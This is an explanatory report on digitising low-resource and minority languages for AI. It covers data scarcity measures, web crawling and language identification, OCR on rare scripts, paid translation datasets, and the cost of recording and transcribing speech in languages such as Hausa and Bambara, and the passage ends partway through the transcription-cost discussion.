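# Digitising low-resource and minority languages for AI: what it takes, who pays, and whether it gives regional developers an edge

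## What makes a language low-resource

People use about 7,000 languages, and AI systems work well in only a small fraction of them. Software that translates, answers questions or transcribes speech is trained on written text, recordings, and material that people have labelled by hand. A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text, speech or labelled data, however many people speak it. Digitising a language means making it usable on digital devices and recording it in digital form, from encoding its script and making keyboards to scanning text and recording speech.

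### Speakers, status and data

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data exists in it. Hausa is the main language of northern Nigeria and southern Niger, and many other West Africans speak it as a second language. Tan and Duan (2026), in *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, cite the language directory Ethnologue's figure of 94 million speakers, while Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *HausaNLP*, give about 120 million first-language and 80 million second-language speakers. Icelandic has about 350,000 native speakers, which *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019-2023* (2020) describes as an almost negligible market.

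Yet developers can find far more Icelandic than Hausa to train on. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports 1.54 billion words of Icelandic and 153 million of Hausa in text gathered from two large web archives. That is roughly 4,400 words per Icelandic speaker and fewer than two per Hausa speaker.

| Language | Speakers or standing | Words of web text in the HPLT collection |
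|---|---|---|
| English | dominant language of the web | 2.86 trillion |
| Icelandic | about 350,000 speakers; national language | 1.54 billion |
| Basque | minority language in Spain | 777 million |
| Welsh | minority language in the United Kingdom | 409 million |
| Hausa | about 94 million speakers | 153 million |
| Javanese | about 69 million speakers | 138 million |

The absolute numbers have since risen, with a later release, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), two to three times larger outside English. The imbalance also extends beyond these six languages. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) describes the same shortfall across the languages of low- and middle-income countries.

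A minority language, meaning one spoken by a minority within a state, may have plenty of data or very little. Basque and Welsh are minority languages, and each has more web text than Hausa. Icelandic has few speakers but is the majority language of Iceland, whose government decided in 2017 to fund a five-year programme of datasets and basic language software. The programme cannot account for most of the Icelandic text on the web, since the HPLT crawls go back to 2012. That text presumably comes from newspapers, schools and offices that already worked in Icelandic. The programme added tools that companies had little commercial reason to build.

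*How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (Pava, Mullaney et al., 2026), a white paper from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), also distinguishes a shortage of data from a shortage of digital infrastructure such as fonts and keyboards. It calls a language without that infrastructure "digitally disadvantaged". Mongolian has sizeable text collections but incomplete script encoding. Welsh has fairly modest collections but robust tools, thanks to government backing. Irish is endangered but well equipped because the state invests in it, whereas Taiwanese Hokkien has tens of millions of speakers but little digital support.

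### The six classes of Joshi and colleagues

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorted nearly 2,500 languages by the number of labelled datasets in the catalogues of two distributors, the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and by the number of Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for unlabelled text. People produce labelled data by annotation, which includes transcribing speech, translating sentences and rating a model's answers.

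| Class | Name | Data | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | almost none of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
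| 4 | The Underdogs | much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Researchers still use the scheme. *Oral to Web* (2026), for instance, places most of Bangladesh's ethnic minority languages in class 0 or 1. But both of the scheme's measures have drawn criticism.

Wikipedia size is the weaker of the two measures. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that it often misstates how much unlabelled text exists in a language, and proposes instead counting text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For example, Joshi and colleagues put Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, in class 3 alongside Hebrew, but the HPLT collection holds 86 million words of Cebuano and ten billion of Hebrew.

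Tan and Duan found that 118 of the 200 most widely spoken languages had no entry in two catalogues similar to those Joshi and colleagues used. They then took the 141 languages with the fewest entries per speaker and traced datasets through citations in research papers. They found 609 datasets in 53 of the languages, but only 356 still had a working public link. The search found 30 datasets for Nepali, which had no catalogue entries, and 196 for Indonesian, which had 34, but only 16 for Hausa, which had 14. It found none for the other 88 languages, though it relied mostly on English-language papers and will have missed some work. Poor record-keeping therefore explains part of the apparent scarcity, but little of it for Hausa.

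*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviews 150 papers on "low-resource" languages and finds no agreed definition of the term. Some papers use it to mean a lack of money or political standing, others a lack of speakers, experts or devices, and others a lack of data or software. Some point to how little say communities have in what gets built. Languages in the same class can differ in all of these respects. Cherokee and Kalaallisut are both in class 1, but Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut is the official language of Greenland and has some 50,000. Cherokee nonetheless has better digital support.

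A language's position can also change. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) gives the example of Arabic, which was once short of resources and is now much less so. Even at a given time, researchers disagree about where a language stands. Muhammad and colleagues call Hausa low-resource. Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, call it "mid-resource" and put it in class 3 or 4, although the original scheme put no African language except Afrikaans above class 2. Class numbers are therefore best read as approximate and specific to the date they were assigned.

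### The stages of digitisation

The Joshi classes are based on how much data already exists. Pava and colleagues look at the digital support a language needs before anyone can create data in it. They estimate that over 6,000 languages lack support on mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications. Their breakdown, adapted from Ethnologue, lists 3,996 languages with no sign of digital support and another 3,304 with only some digital content or encoding tools. Only 529 have a spell-checker, localised software or machine translation, and 33 of those have voice assistants. Stanford University (2025) similarly reports that major operating systems and browsers support between 50 and 100 languages that also have the fonts and keyboards to work across devices.

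The white paper's diagram, which Stanford HAI also describes in words, starts with a language that exists only in speech and then goes through roughly the following stages.

1. Orthography. A community, often with linguists, settles on a writing system and on spelling rules.
2. Script encoding. Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode Standard fixes which number stands for which character. Devices have no common way to store or exchange a script that Unicode leaves out.
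3. Fonts and keyboards. Fonts display the characters and keyboards let people enter them. Software makers also need local formats for dates, numbers and plurals before they can translate their menus.
4. Digitised text and audio. People scan books and manuscripts, convert the images to text with optical character recognition, and record and transcribe speech.
5. Basic tools, such as spell-checking, search and machine translation.
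6. Advanced tools, such as voice assistants and e-learning software.

Real projects do not follow this order strictly. Designers may work on fonts while the encoding is still under discussion, and a problem at one stage often sends people back to an earlier one. Some communities also do not want to go through these stages. Many languages are predominantly oral, meaning that people use them almost entirely in speech and few read or write them fluently, and some communities would rather not have a script. Pava and colleagues start from the community's own decision.

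The early stages matter for AI because developers gather most training text from what people have typed. Someone who cannot type a language on a phone will send a voice message or switch to a language the phone supports. People then write no forum posts, news comments or encyclopedia articles in the first language, so web crawlers have nothing to collect. Without text, developers cannot build the spell-checker or translation system that would make writing easier, and people keep writing in the other language.

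Partial support also causes problems. Fongbe, a language of Benin with about two million speakers, marks tone with accents. Adjovi and colleagues found that some Fongbe collections keep the accents and others strip them out, which makes the collections hard to combine. Text that is already online can also go unrecognised. Developers select training data using language identification, which automatically labels the language of a text. According to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), the archive's labelling tool can identify 160 languages, but not Sardinian or Cornish.

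### How a language model uses data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure training data in them. Software usually builds the list of tokens in advance from a sample of text. If the sample contains little Hausa, few Hausa words get their own token, and the software splits the rest into short fragments. A Hausa sentence then takes more tokens, and more computing, than the same sentence in English. Muhammad and colleagues list this among the obstacles to including Hausa in large models.

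In pre-training, the first phase of training, a model predicts missing or upcoming tokens across a very large body of unlabelled text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Tasks vary widely in how much labelled data they need. Joshi and colleagues estimated that competitive machine translation needs millions of examples and question answering around 100,000, though those figures date from 2020 and describe older methods.

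Cross-lingual transfer, a model's use in one language of what it learned from data in others, makes the low-resource case less hopeless than it looks from such numbers. Adjovi and colleagues cite an experiment with XLM-R, a model pre-trained on text in many languages. After fine-tuning on 1,000 Fongbe sentences, it scored 71.2 out of 100 at picking out dates and the names of people, places and organisations. (The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's picks that were correct with the share of the true items it found.) They report that this matches European languages with ten times the training data. The result is encouraging, but the task is narrow. Many names look alike across languages, and a model can spot them without being able to write a decent paragraph of Fongbe.

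Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text or speech that one model generates to train another. For example, they can machine-translate large amounts of English text into a low-resource language. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) notes that this is cheap, but that the output may lack linguistic precision and cultural context.

Developers need separate data to evaluate a model. They test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with reference answers, which they should keep out of the training data. Somebody has to write or translate those tasks and check them. Fongbe has benchmarks for translation, names and parts of speech, but Adjovi and colleagues found it missing from the main African benchmarks for sentiment, emotion and reasoning. Developers therefore have no standard test to support a claim that a model reasons well in Fongbe.

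### Speech recognition and word error rate

Speech recognition is the automatic conversion of speech into text. Developers typically train a system on recordings paired with transcripts, and then score it by comparing its output with a human transcript of new recordings. The usual measure is word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words in the human transcript

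If a speaker says ten words and the system gets one wrong and drops another, the word error rate is 20%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts many words nobody said. The measure works less well for languages with unsettled spelling, because reasonable variants count as errors, and for languages with long words that carry many endings, because one wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error.

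Pava and colleagues report that OpenAI's Whisper covers about 100 languages and Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech over 1,000. Coverage means only that a system produces output in a language, however many errors it makes. The usual method trains on transcripts, which unwritten languages lack, so researchers try to build systems that don't need text in those languages. In 2022 Meta built one that translates spoken Hokkien into spoken English without any written Hokkien.

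### Who builds the models

*Mind the (Language) Gap* distinguishes three approaches to building language models for low-resource languages. Massively multilingual models cover 100 languages or more, and large American companies build most of them. Regional multilingual models usually cover 10 to 20 low-resource languages, use smaller training sets, and come from academics, governments and nonprofits in the Global South. Single-language models come from a mix of public and private developers, and are either trained on one language from the start or fine-tuned from an existing model. A model that covers more languages has more to transfer from, but its developers can give each language less attention.

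A general-purpose model is a large model built for all tasks and many languages, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A regional developer is a company, public body or research group that builds models mainly for the languages of one country or region. Local data may help regional developers compete with general-purpose models.

The first question is whether a lack of data is the main constraint. If it is, more Hausa text and speech should produce clearly better Hausa systems. If models already learn most of what they need through transfer from other languages, or if the main shortage is of computing power, staff or money, more data will help less than its collectors hope. The need for data may also differ between fluency in a language and region-embedded knowledge, meaning facts recorded mainly in local-language or specialised local sources and thinly elsewhere.

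Owning data gives a developer an advantage only if the data is exclusive, meaning that the developer can use it and rivals cannot readily obtain or reproduce it. A regional developer might be right that a shortage of data is the bottleneck, spend years collecting more, and still gain no lead, because a larger company can license the same newspaper archive or pay other speakers to make similar recordings.

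## Finding, digitising and labelling written text

Anyone building a text collection for a small language starts with what its speakers have already written. They have to find that text, download or scan it, check its language, remove duplicates and unusable text, establish whether the law allows its use, and pay or persuade people to label some of it. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria, describes most of these steps for African languages. The lab's AfirkaLLM project aims to build open datasets and models for 40 of these languages.

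### Getting pages into the crawl

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but by the lab's figures, pages in those languages make up only 0.057% of Common Crawl. That number comes from automatic labels that cover only 28 African languages. Pages in the others are counted as something else, so the true share is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

A web crawler starts from a list of addresses, downloads those pages and follows their links to more pages. If few sites link to a community newspaper in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, the crawler may never reach it. The lab therefore asked speakers to suggest starting addresses. Eighty-five contributors in 19 countries supplied 700 of them in 34 languages, about eight per contributor.

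Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl then collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains. The lab credits the campaign with a 38-fold expansion in African domains and 343,000 additional African-language pages. Compared with the previous crawl, pages in Setswana rose by 279%, in Sango by 259% and in Luganda by 160%. Some of the rise may come from other changes between the two crawls, and percentage increases are easily large when the starting count is low. Still, this was a lot of text for a few hours' work per person. The new pages also went into a free public archive that developers anywhere can use.

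### How mislabelling hides text

Developers find text in a particular language by searching the archive for pages with that language's label, so they miss pages that are mislabelled. Data Science for Social Impact gives the examples of a Hausa page labelled as Arabic and a Chichewa forum post labelled as English.

Errors in the other direction do as much harm, because small languages are so rare on the web that even a tool with a very low error rate can produce a useless collection. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports an average false positive rate of 0.006% across 1,351 languages for GlotLID, a widely used language identification tool. If an archive holds a billion pages and 1,000 of them are in a small language, a tool with that rate would wrongly label about 60,000 other pages as that language, and only about one in 60 pages with that label would be genuine.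 Real errors are less evenly spread, since they cluster around similar languages and junk text.

CommonLID is a test set for checking such tools on real web text. Its pages came from two Common Crawl releases and an older multilingual collection, with existing tools used to guess the language. More than 80 volunteers then chose a language they knew and highlighted the lines written in it. Anyone who annotated at least 100 documents could become a co-author of the paper. Most contributors annotated between 100 and 200, though five annotated more than 2,000.

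The finished set has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects. Uzbek has 43,189 lines, while 31 languages have 100 or fewer and four have only one. More than one person labelled about an eighth of the annotated lines. Their labels conflicted in 3.2% of cases, and more than half of the conflicts were over which kind of Arabic a line was in.

The team ran eight identification tools on CommonLID and on five other test sets, including FLORES+, which consists of clean, professionally translated sentences. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the languages each tool supports, so the rows are not directly comparable.

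| Tool | Languages supported in CommonLID | Score on CommonLID | Score on FLORES+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 87.8 |
| fastText | 74 | 72.6 | 92.2 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 96.5 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 90.4 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 67.9 |

Every tool in the table does worse on web text than on clean sentences, and GlotLID drops by 28 points. One likely reason for GlotLID's drop is that, for most of the smaller languages, the only text available to train an identifier is religious, mainly Bible translations, which is very different from the shop listings and forum posts it has to recognise on the web.

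General-purpose models did not solve the problem either. On a pooled sample from all six test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.6 on African languages, against GlotLID's 90.6. On 76 more widely supported languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5. Data Science for Social Impact presents the 24-point gap on African languages as a result on CommonLID, but the pooled sample also includes Bible text, which makes up most of GlotLID's training data for many small languages, so the gap on ordinary web pages may be smaller. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may also have narrowed it.

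The lab goes further and argues that much of Africa's missing data "was never missing" and only had the wrong label. CommonLID makes this plausible but doesn't measure it. Its pages for annotation were selected using existing tools, so a language that none of them recognise was unlikely to be included. Some volunteers at the annotation events found few documents in their language to work on. Better identification will recover some text, but how much is still unknown.

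The lab shortlisted 892,000 pages from the enlarged crawl and kept a page only if AfroLID and GlotLID independently agreed on an African language. That left 109,062 pages, or 12% of the shortlist. Given AfroLID's score in the table, the rule must have discarded a good deal of genuine text along with the false matches. That is sensible for languages so small that a few thousand wrong pages would outnumber the right ones. The lab does not explain why the total is less than a third of the 343,000 pages that the campaign supposedly added, but counts of "African-language pages" evidently depend a great deal on who labels them.

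### Duplicates, licences and what is left

The lab combined the newly crawled, confirmed pages with existing open collections, including HPLT, FineWeb-2, MADLAD-400 and Wikipedia, which gave it about 26.6 million documents. It removed roughly nine million that were too short to use and one million exact duplicates. The remaining 16.5 million documents contain 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. The new pages equal less than 1% of those documents in number. Nearly all the rest came from collections that other developers can also download.

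Five languages account for two-thirds of the tokens, and Afrikaans and Kiswahili alone account for about half. Another 173 languages have fewer than a million tokens each and together make up 0.1 per cent of the total. The averages in this table follow from those figures.

| Group | Languages | Share of tokens | Average tokens per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest | 5 | about 67% | 2.5 billion |
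| Middle | 78 | about 33% | 79 million |
| Under a million tokens each | 173 | about 0.1% | 108,000 |

If a word takes two tokens, the average of 108,000 tokens is about 54,000 words, the length of a short novel. Most of the 173 languages fall below that average, and 86 of them have fewer than 10,000 tokens, so everything the lab could find in each of those would fit in a long magazine article. That might be enough to start a word list for a spell-checker, but it is far too little to pre-train a language model. Developers of general-purpose models use trillions of tokens, and the entire African collection comes to less than 1% of that. The lab tries to reduce the imbalance between languages by reweighting them during training, but this doesn't add any new text.

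The count of 256 is slightly imprecise. For instance, Kiswahili appears under two language codes. The lab deliberately keeps dialects separate so that it doesn't merge Nigerian and Ghanaian varieties just because their labels match.

Other groups have built similar pipelines. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) assembled an open corpus for South Africa's eleven official written languages, nine of which are low-resource, using reproducible filtering steps. Careful cleaning seems to be worthwhile. *Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026) reports that curating each language separately improved results by up to 16.9% relative to uncurated text, though this is the best case and comes from a data-curation company with an interest in the result. This approach also requires enough text to select from, which a language with 10,000 tokens lacks.

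Clearing rights can mean either asking permission or using only text that needs none. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues used only such text for Common Corpus, which contains about two trillion tokens that are out of copyright or openly licensed. Data Science for Social Impact instead records the licence and origin of every source, so that later users can see what they may do with each part. Researchers can also lose permission, as they did with JW300, a large collection of translated text they had used for years, according to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues.

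### Machine-translated pages

Filters for language, length and exact duplication let through bad machine translations, which are common in small-language text. A clumsy translation into Inuktitut still consists mostly of Inuktitut words, so a language identifier will usually classify it as Inuktitut.

A 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, cited by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, found that the automatic language labels in many large web datasets were inaccurate and that the errors harmed the models trained on them. More recent checks have also found pages that are labelled correctly but contain poor text.

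Volunteers on the Wikipedia editions of four African languages estimated for MIT Technology Review (2025) that between 40% and 60% of articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained such passages. The African estimates rest on the impressions of a few people, though they probably know the sites better than anyone else. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) points out that some of the people who post such pages mean to help but do not know the language well enough to tell whether the output is right.

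Poor machine translations on Wikipedia matter more for small languages because Wikipedia is sometimes their largest source of online text. Developers train translation systems on those pages, people use the systems to write more pages, and developers then train the next system on them. English has poor machine translations too, but they are mixed with trillions of tokens of other writing.

The Wikimedia movement's Language Committee agreed to close Greenlandic Wikipedia because of its poor quality. In Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a committee member explained that although Greenlandic, or Kalaallisut, has official status, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to the site in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The member added that much of the content came from machines, at first experimental translators and later AI tools such as Google Translate,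 and was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Closing the site prevents more of this text from being added, but doesn't remove the copies in older crawls and the datasets built from them.

The case also suggests that volume is a poor measure of data. Greenlandic has less text without its encyclopedia, but a developer who wants a model to write decent Greenlandic is probably better off without it. A few hundred pages by competent writers would be more useful. Someone who reads the language has to find those pages, and the AfirkaLLM filters, as the lab describes them, do not include that step.

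### Scanning and optical character recognition

When a language has too little text online, the next place to look is on paper. For many languages, the most complete printed source is religious. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues mention one Bible collection in over 1,000 languages and another dataset, also largely religious, in 2,110. Researchers in Ghana have also used parliamentary debates and news reports. In *GlotOCR Bench*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) call digitised books and scanned documents "a largely untapped source of training data" for low-resource and historical languages.

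Recent systems for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scans into text, are mostly vision-language models. These take an image and produce text one token at a time, using language patterns learned in training as well as the shapes on the page. Those patterns help a great deal with smudged English, but much less with a script that was rare in the training data.

Kargaran and colleagues tested 14 of these models on 158 scripts. They rendered real sentences as images, each in a suitable font, and had the models transcribe them. A transcription passed if no more than 5% of its characters were wrong. The best overall model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, passed on 95.3% of sentences in the Latin script and 82.7% in nine other well-supported scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari. On the remaining 148 scripts the average was 7.7%, and most models scored below 1%.

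The 148 scripts include ancient ones such as Linear B, and the team had fewer than 100 samples for 68 of them, so 7.7% does not predict the result for any particular living language. But the group also includes Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use. Models did much better than the average on some scripts, though even the strongest could handle no more than about thirty scripts. The two commercial systems tested were a low-cost Google model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was already a year old, and the best models of late 2026 may do better.

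The models mostly returned text in the wrong script. On average, 68.4% of outputs were in a different script from the source, only 12.5% were in the right one, and only 6% were blank. A model might return Devanagari, the script of Hindi, for a page of Gujarati, or Arabic for a page of Thaana, the script of the Maldives. Plausible text in the wrong script is harder for a librarian to notice than a blank page, so it can end up in the wrong language's collection.

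Giving GPT-4.1 the name of the language and script, together with the exact set of characters in the image, did not change its OCR results for 125 of 149 scripts. The models seem to have had too little exposure to these scripts to read or write them at all. OCR therefore works worst for the scripts with the least text online, where scanned books would add the most.

Languages in the Latin script have a milder form of the same problem. Models confuse the Icelandic letter þ with p, for instance, presumably because they were trained on so much English. Tone marks are at greater risk, because a sentence of 60 characters can contain three errors and still pass the 5% rule, and in Fongbe three missing accents can mean three wrong words. Arabic script has optional vowel marks and many letters that differ only by dots, and the models' scores varied widely among the languages that use it.

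All these results come from computer-drawn images, which are easier to read than real scans. When the team simulated aged paper, worn ink and poor resolution, the pass rate on Latin text fell by a relative 13.8% for GPT-4.1 and 19.7% for olmOCR-2, an open model. A real water-stained mission newspaper from 1910 may well be harder to read than these simulations.

Developers can work on recognising a script themselves instead of waiting for the large companies to add it. *GlotOCR Bench* includes free software that turns text into images, which anyone may use to make training examples from text they already have. However, the typical low-resource script has only one font in the Google Fonts collection, so a model trained this way may struggle with other typefaces. *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes fine-tuning open models of 3 to 11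 billion parameters, small by current standards, to read Manchu and also give a version in Latin letters. *What Can Low Resource Languages Learn From Each Other?* (2026) reports that a single model merged from systems for ten Indian scripts recognised about 2% more words on average than the separate models did. The gain is modest, but it comes from combining what the separate models had already learned about related scripts, without the large datasets that new scripts usually require.

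Cost is becoming less of an obstacle for the well-supported scripts. The open model dots.ocr matched Gemini on rare scripts and came within five points of it on the others, and an archive can run it on its own machines without paying a fee per page. Where no model can read the script, people have to type the text in or correct it line by line, and their wages become the main expense.

### Paying people to label text

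Crawling and scanning produce running text, but translation systems also need examples of correct output, usually the same sentence in two languages. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (Gyamfi, Azunre and colleagues, 2026) describes 41,513 such pairs between English and five Ghanaian languages: Twi, Fante, Ewe, Ga and Kusaal. Google funded the work, and the translators were fluent, paid professionals. Twi has 14,875 pairs, and Fante and Ewe have about 5,000 each.

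Other African datasets are of a similar size or smaller. Gyamfi and colleagues list these among others:

- MAFAND-MT, professional news translations in 16 languages, with 1,466 to 7,838 pairs in each
- MasakhaPOS, sentences with every word marked as a noun, verb and so on, in 20 languages, with 1,200 to 1,500 sentences in each
- AsanteTwiSenti, 10,095 tweets in Asante Twi with labels for positive or negative feeling, selected from more than 30,000
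- an earlier set of 25,421 sentence pairs in English and Akuapem Twi

Datasets this small can still be useful because fine-tuning builds on a model that has already learned from other languages. In 2023, a Twi–French system trained on 10,708 pairs, with English as an intermediate language, beat Google Translate by 7% on its developers' own test set. Google's system has changed since then, so the result is better evidence of what a small dataset could achieve than of which system is better now.

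The content of the sentences matters as well as their number. The Ghanaian team took source texts from Wikipedia, from books such as *Oliver Twist* and from cultural collections. It kept only complete sentences and left out any that began with a pronoun. It also deliberately included proverbs, everyday phrases and several dialects of each language. A Twi translation of Dickens can teach a model Twi grammar, but it contains nothing about Ghana. A developer who wants text that contains regional knowledge has to pay people to write new material or to label existing text by local writers.

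Developers face the same choice with instruction examples, the questions paired with good answers that they use in fine-tuning. Translating an English set is quick, but the result will be full of questions an American might ask. Writing new examples takes longer and needs people who know what a Kusaal-speaking farmer would want to know. Lombard and colleagues note that it is still unclear how far this kind of fine-tuning helps with new tasks when both the model and the language's data are small, so a buyer cannot yet be sure how many examples would be enough.

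Tests need even more care, because a bad test can hide faults in everything else. If the questions are translated from English, a model can score well if it has learned about the English-speaking world and can process slightly stilted sentences. CommonLID avoids part of this problem by using text that people originally wrote in the language, and comparing its scores with those on FLORES+ gives some idea of how much translated tests can overstate a model's ability. However, CommonLID only tests language identification. A test of medical or legal knowledge in Ewe needs doctors or lawyers who write Ewe, and they are harder to recruit than translators.

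The Ghanaian translators received money, while the CommonLID volunteers received authorship. Authorship suited CommonLID because it recruited mainly researchers, whose careers benefit from publications. It would be a poor reward for a retired schoolteacher who is one of the best living writers of a language.

### How much is enough

With budgets this small, a community needs some idea of what to collect first. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a more multilingual internet, convened a working group on the "minimum viable dataset", its term for the least data a language needs for a given purpose. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* announced the resulting report in 2026. The framework lets each community choose its own goal, such as making the language searchable, building translation tools or eventually supporting more advanced AI. It covers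 cultural accuracy and community control as well as the amount of data because, in CODI's view, a system can translate a language without representing the people who speak it.

The group's working paper *MVD Progression Roadmap* (Vergnolle and McNulty, 2026), a proposal circulated that April, describes how this might work with three tiers. The lowest covers search, spelling and a first digital presence, the middle covers translation, speech recognition and answering questions, and the highest covers generative AI. A community would pick a tier, look up its requirements for data, governance and cultural quality, and subtract what it already has to find the work that remains. Vergnolle suggested that communities instead assess their position before choosing a target.

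The starting point matters because a community that starts from the goal may commit to a chatbot when it has only 10,000 tokens of text, whereas one that starts from an inventory may settle for a spell-checker and never ask for more. The group was still debating a related point in late May, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Please review MVD Final Report v4 by 03 June 2026*, asked members whether the tiers describe where a language stands or set the minimum needed for a capability. The second reading would be more useful to a funder, who could then estimate the cost of closing the gap. It is also harder to defend, because the amount of data a task requires keeps falling as models get better at cross-lingual transfer. CODI plans to turn the framework into a practical toolkit next.

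## Recording and transcribing speech, and what it costs

Crawlers and scanners can only collect what people have written down. Roughly 3,000 languages have an established writing system, but Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) argue in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* that almost nobody writes in most of the African ones. They group predominantly oral languages by literacy. Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba have an adult literature and many readers. Bambara, Wolof and Lingala have fairly settled spelling and some official documents, translations and children's books, but few fluent readers and very few confident writers. Most of the others have at most a few translated passages, often from the Bible.

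A developer who wants a lot of Bambara data therefore has to record it. Many people would also use the resulting software through speech. CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that provides language services in crises, built a text chatbot called Hajiya in north-east Nigeria. According to its *Designing your project*, community members told the developers that people with poor reading and writing skills found the chatbot hard to use.

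*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 70% of the publicly documented datasets for Kenyan languages contain only text. More than 50 of the country's 60 or so languages have no public digital resources.

### Read sentences and spontaneous speech

Developers can get recordings with matching transcripts by recording people reading prepared sentences aloud, or by recording people talking freely and having someone write down what they said.

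Recording people reading aloud is cheaper because the transcript already exists, and a reviewer only has to check that the speaker read it correctly. But it requires speakers who can read the language, and many sentences for them to read. Wanzare and colleagues found in pilot trials in Kenya that one hour of approved recordings takes 800 to 1,000 sentences. When CLEAR Global began collecting Shuwa Arabic in Nigeria, it found only about 1,500 usable sentences. It let up to three people record each one, which would give about five hours of speech at the Kenyan rate. The target was 50 to 100 hours, so linguists had to write more sentences.

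Helpers can partly overcome the literacy problem, as in NaijaVoices, a speech dataset that *Voice of a Continent* (2025) describes as about 1,800 hours split roughly equally between Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Facilitators ran the recording app and helped contributors with borderline literacy pronounce the sentences. This method still requires some reading ability, which few Bambara speakers have.

The available text may also be unsuitable. Copyright-free texts are usually older and can sound dated, as Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice navbar changes and spontaneous speech* points out. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025), in *Swivuriso*, took sentences for seven South African languages from sources that included a farming magazine, a government newspaper and manuals for goat keepers. Some of the sentences turned out to be in English. In one recording, the speaker translated part of an English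 sentence into isiZulu while reading, so the recording did not match its transcript and the evaluation counted correct output as an error.

To collect spontaneous speech, a project needs questions or pictures that get people talking. The Kenyan team prepared 4,727 written questions and 5,469 images, and contributors spoke for up to 90 seconds about the ones they chose. The South African team trained its question writers to ask "What is your favourite fruit, and why?", because without "and why" most people would answer in one word. These recordings contain the hesitations, regional expressions and switches between languages that a system will have to handle in use, but they come without a transcript.

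Marivate and colleagues have some evidence that the difference between read and spontaneous speech matters. They fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's Whisper on NCHLT, an older South African collection of read speech, and another on their own mixture of read and spontaneous speech. The first copy had a word error rate of 14% on NCHLT and 71% on the new recordings. The second had 29% on NCHLT and 24% on the new recordings. The two collections also differ in topics and recording conditions, among other things, so spontaneity may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who tested the first copy only on read speech would have badly overestimated its accuracy.

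CLEAR Global's *Read voice data versus spontaneous voice data* describes read speech as the usual first step for a new language, because it is clean and predictable, and spontaneous speech as essential for a system that has to work in real conditions. Starting with read speech suits Hausa, but a language with few readers may have to start with spontaneous speech and pay for the transcription.

### How long Bambara takes to transcribe

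Bambara has more than 15 million first- and second-language speakers, mainly in Mali. RobotsMali, a research lab in the capital, Bamako, recorded 612 hours of people answering spoken questions. Diarra and colleagues at the lab then measured how long it took to transcribe part of the recordings accurately.

Software cut the recordings into segments averaging 2.2 seconds, and an existing speech recognition model drafted a transcript of each. Ten transcribers with native proficiency listened to the segments and corrected the drafts. All nine who answered a survey had a university education, but for five this was their first online annotation job. Six had studied Bambara for less than three years, which is normal in Mali, where schools teach in French and people have few chances to study Bambara formally before university.

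Working from home, the team of ten corrected 53.6 hours of audio in 25 working days. Diarra and colleagues put the labour at 36 hours for each hour of audio, although their numbers come to about 37. The calculation assumes that everyone worked a full eight-hour day. The labelling software was logged as open for about nine hours a day on average, and 15 for one person, which suggests that people left it running. Speed ranged from 21 to 66 segments per hour.

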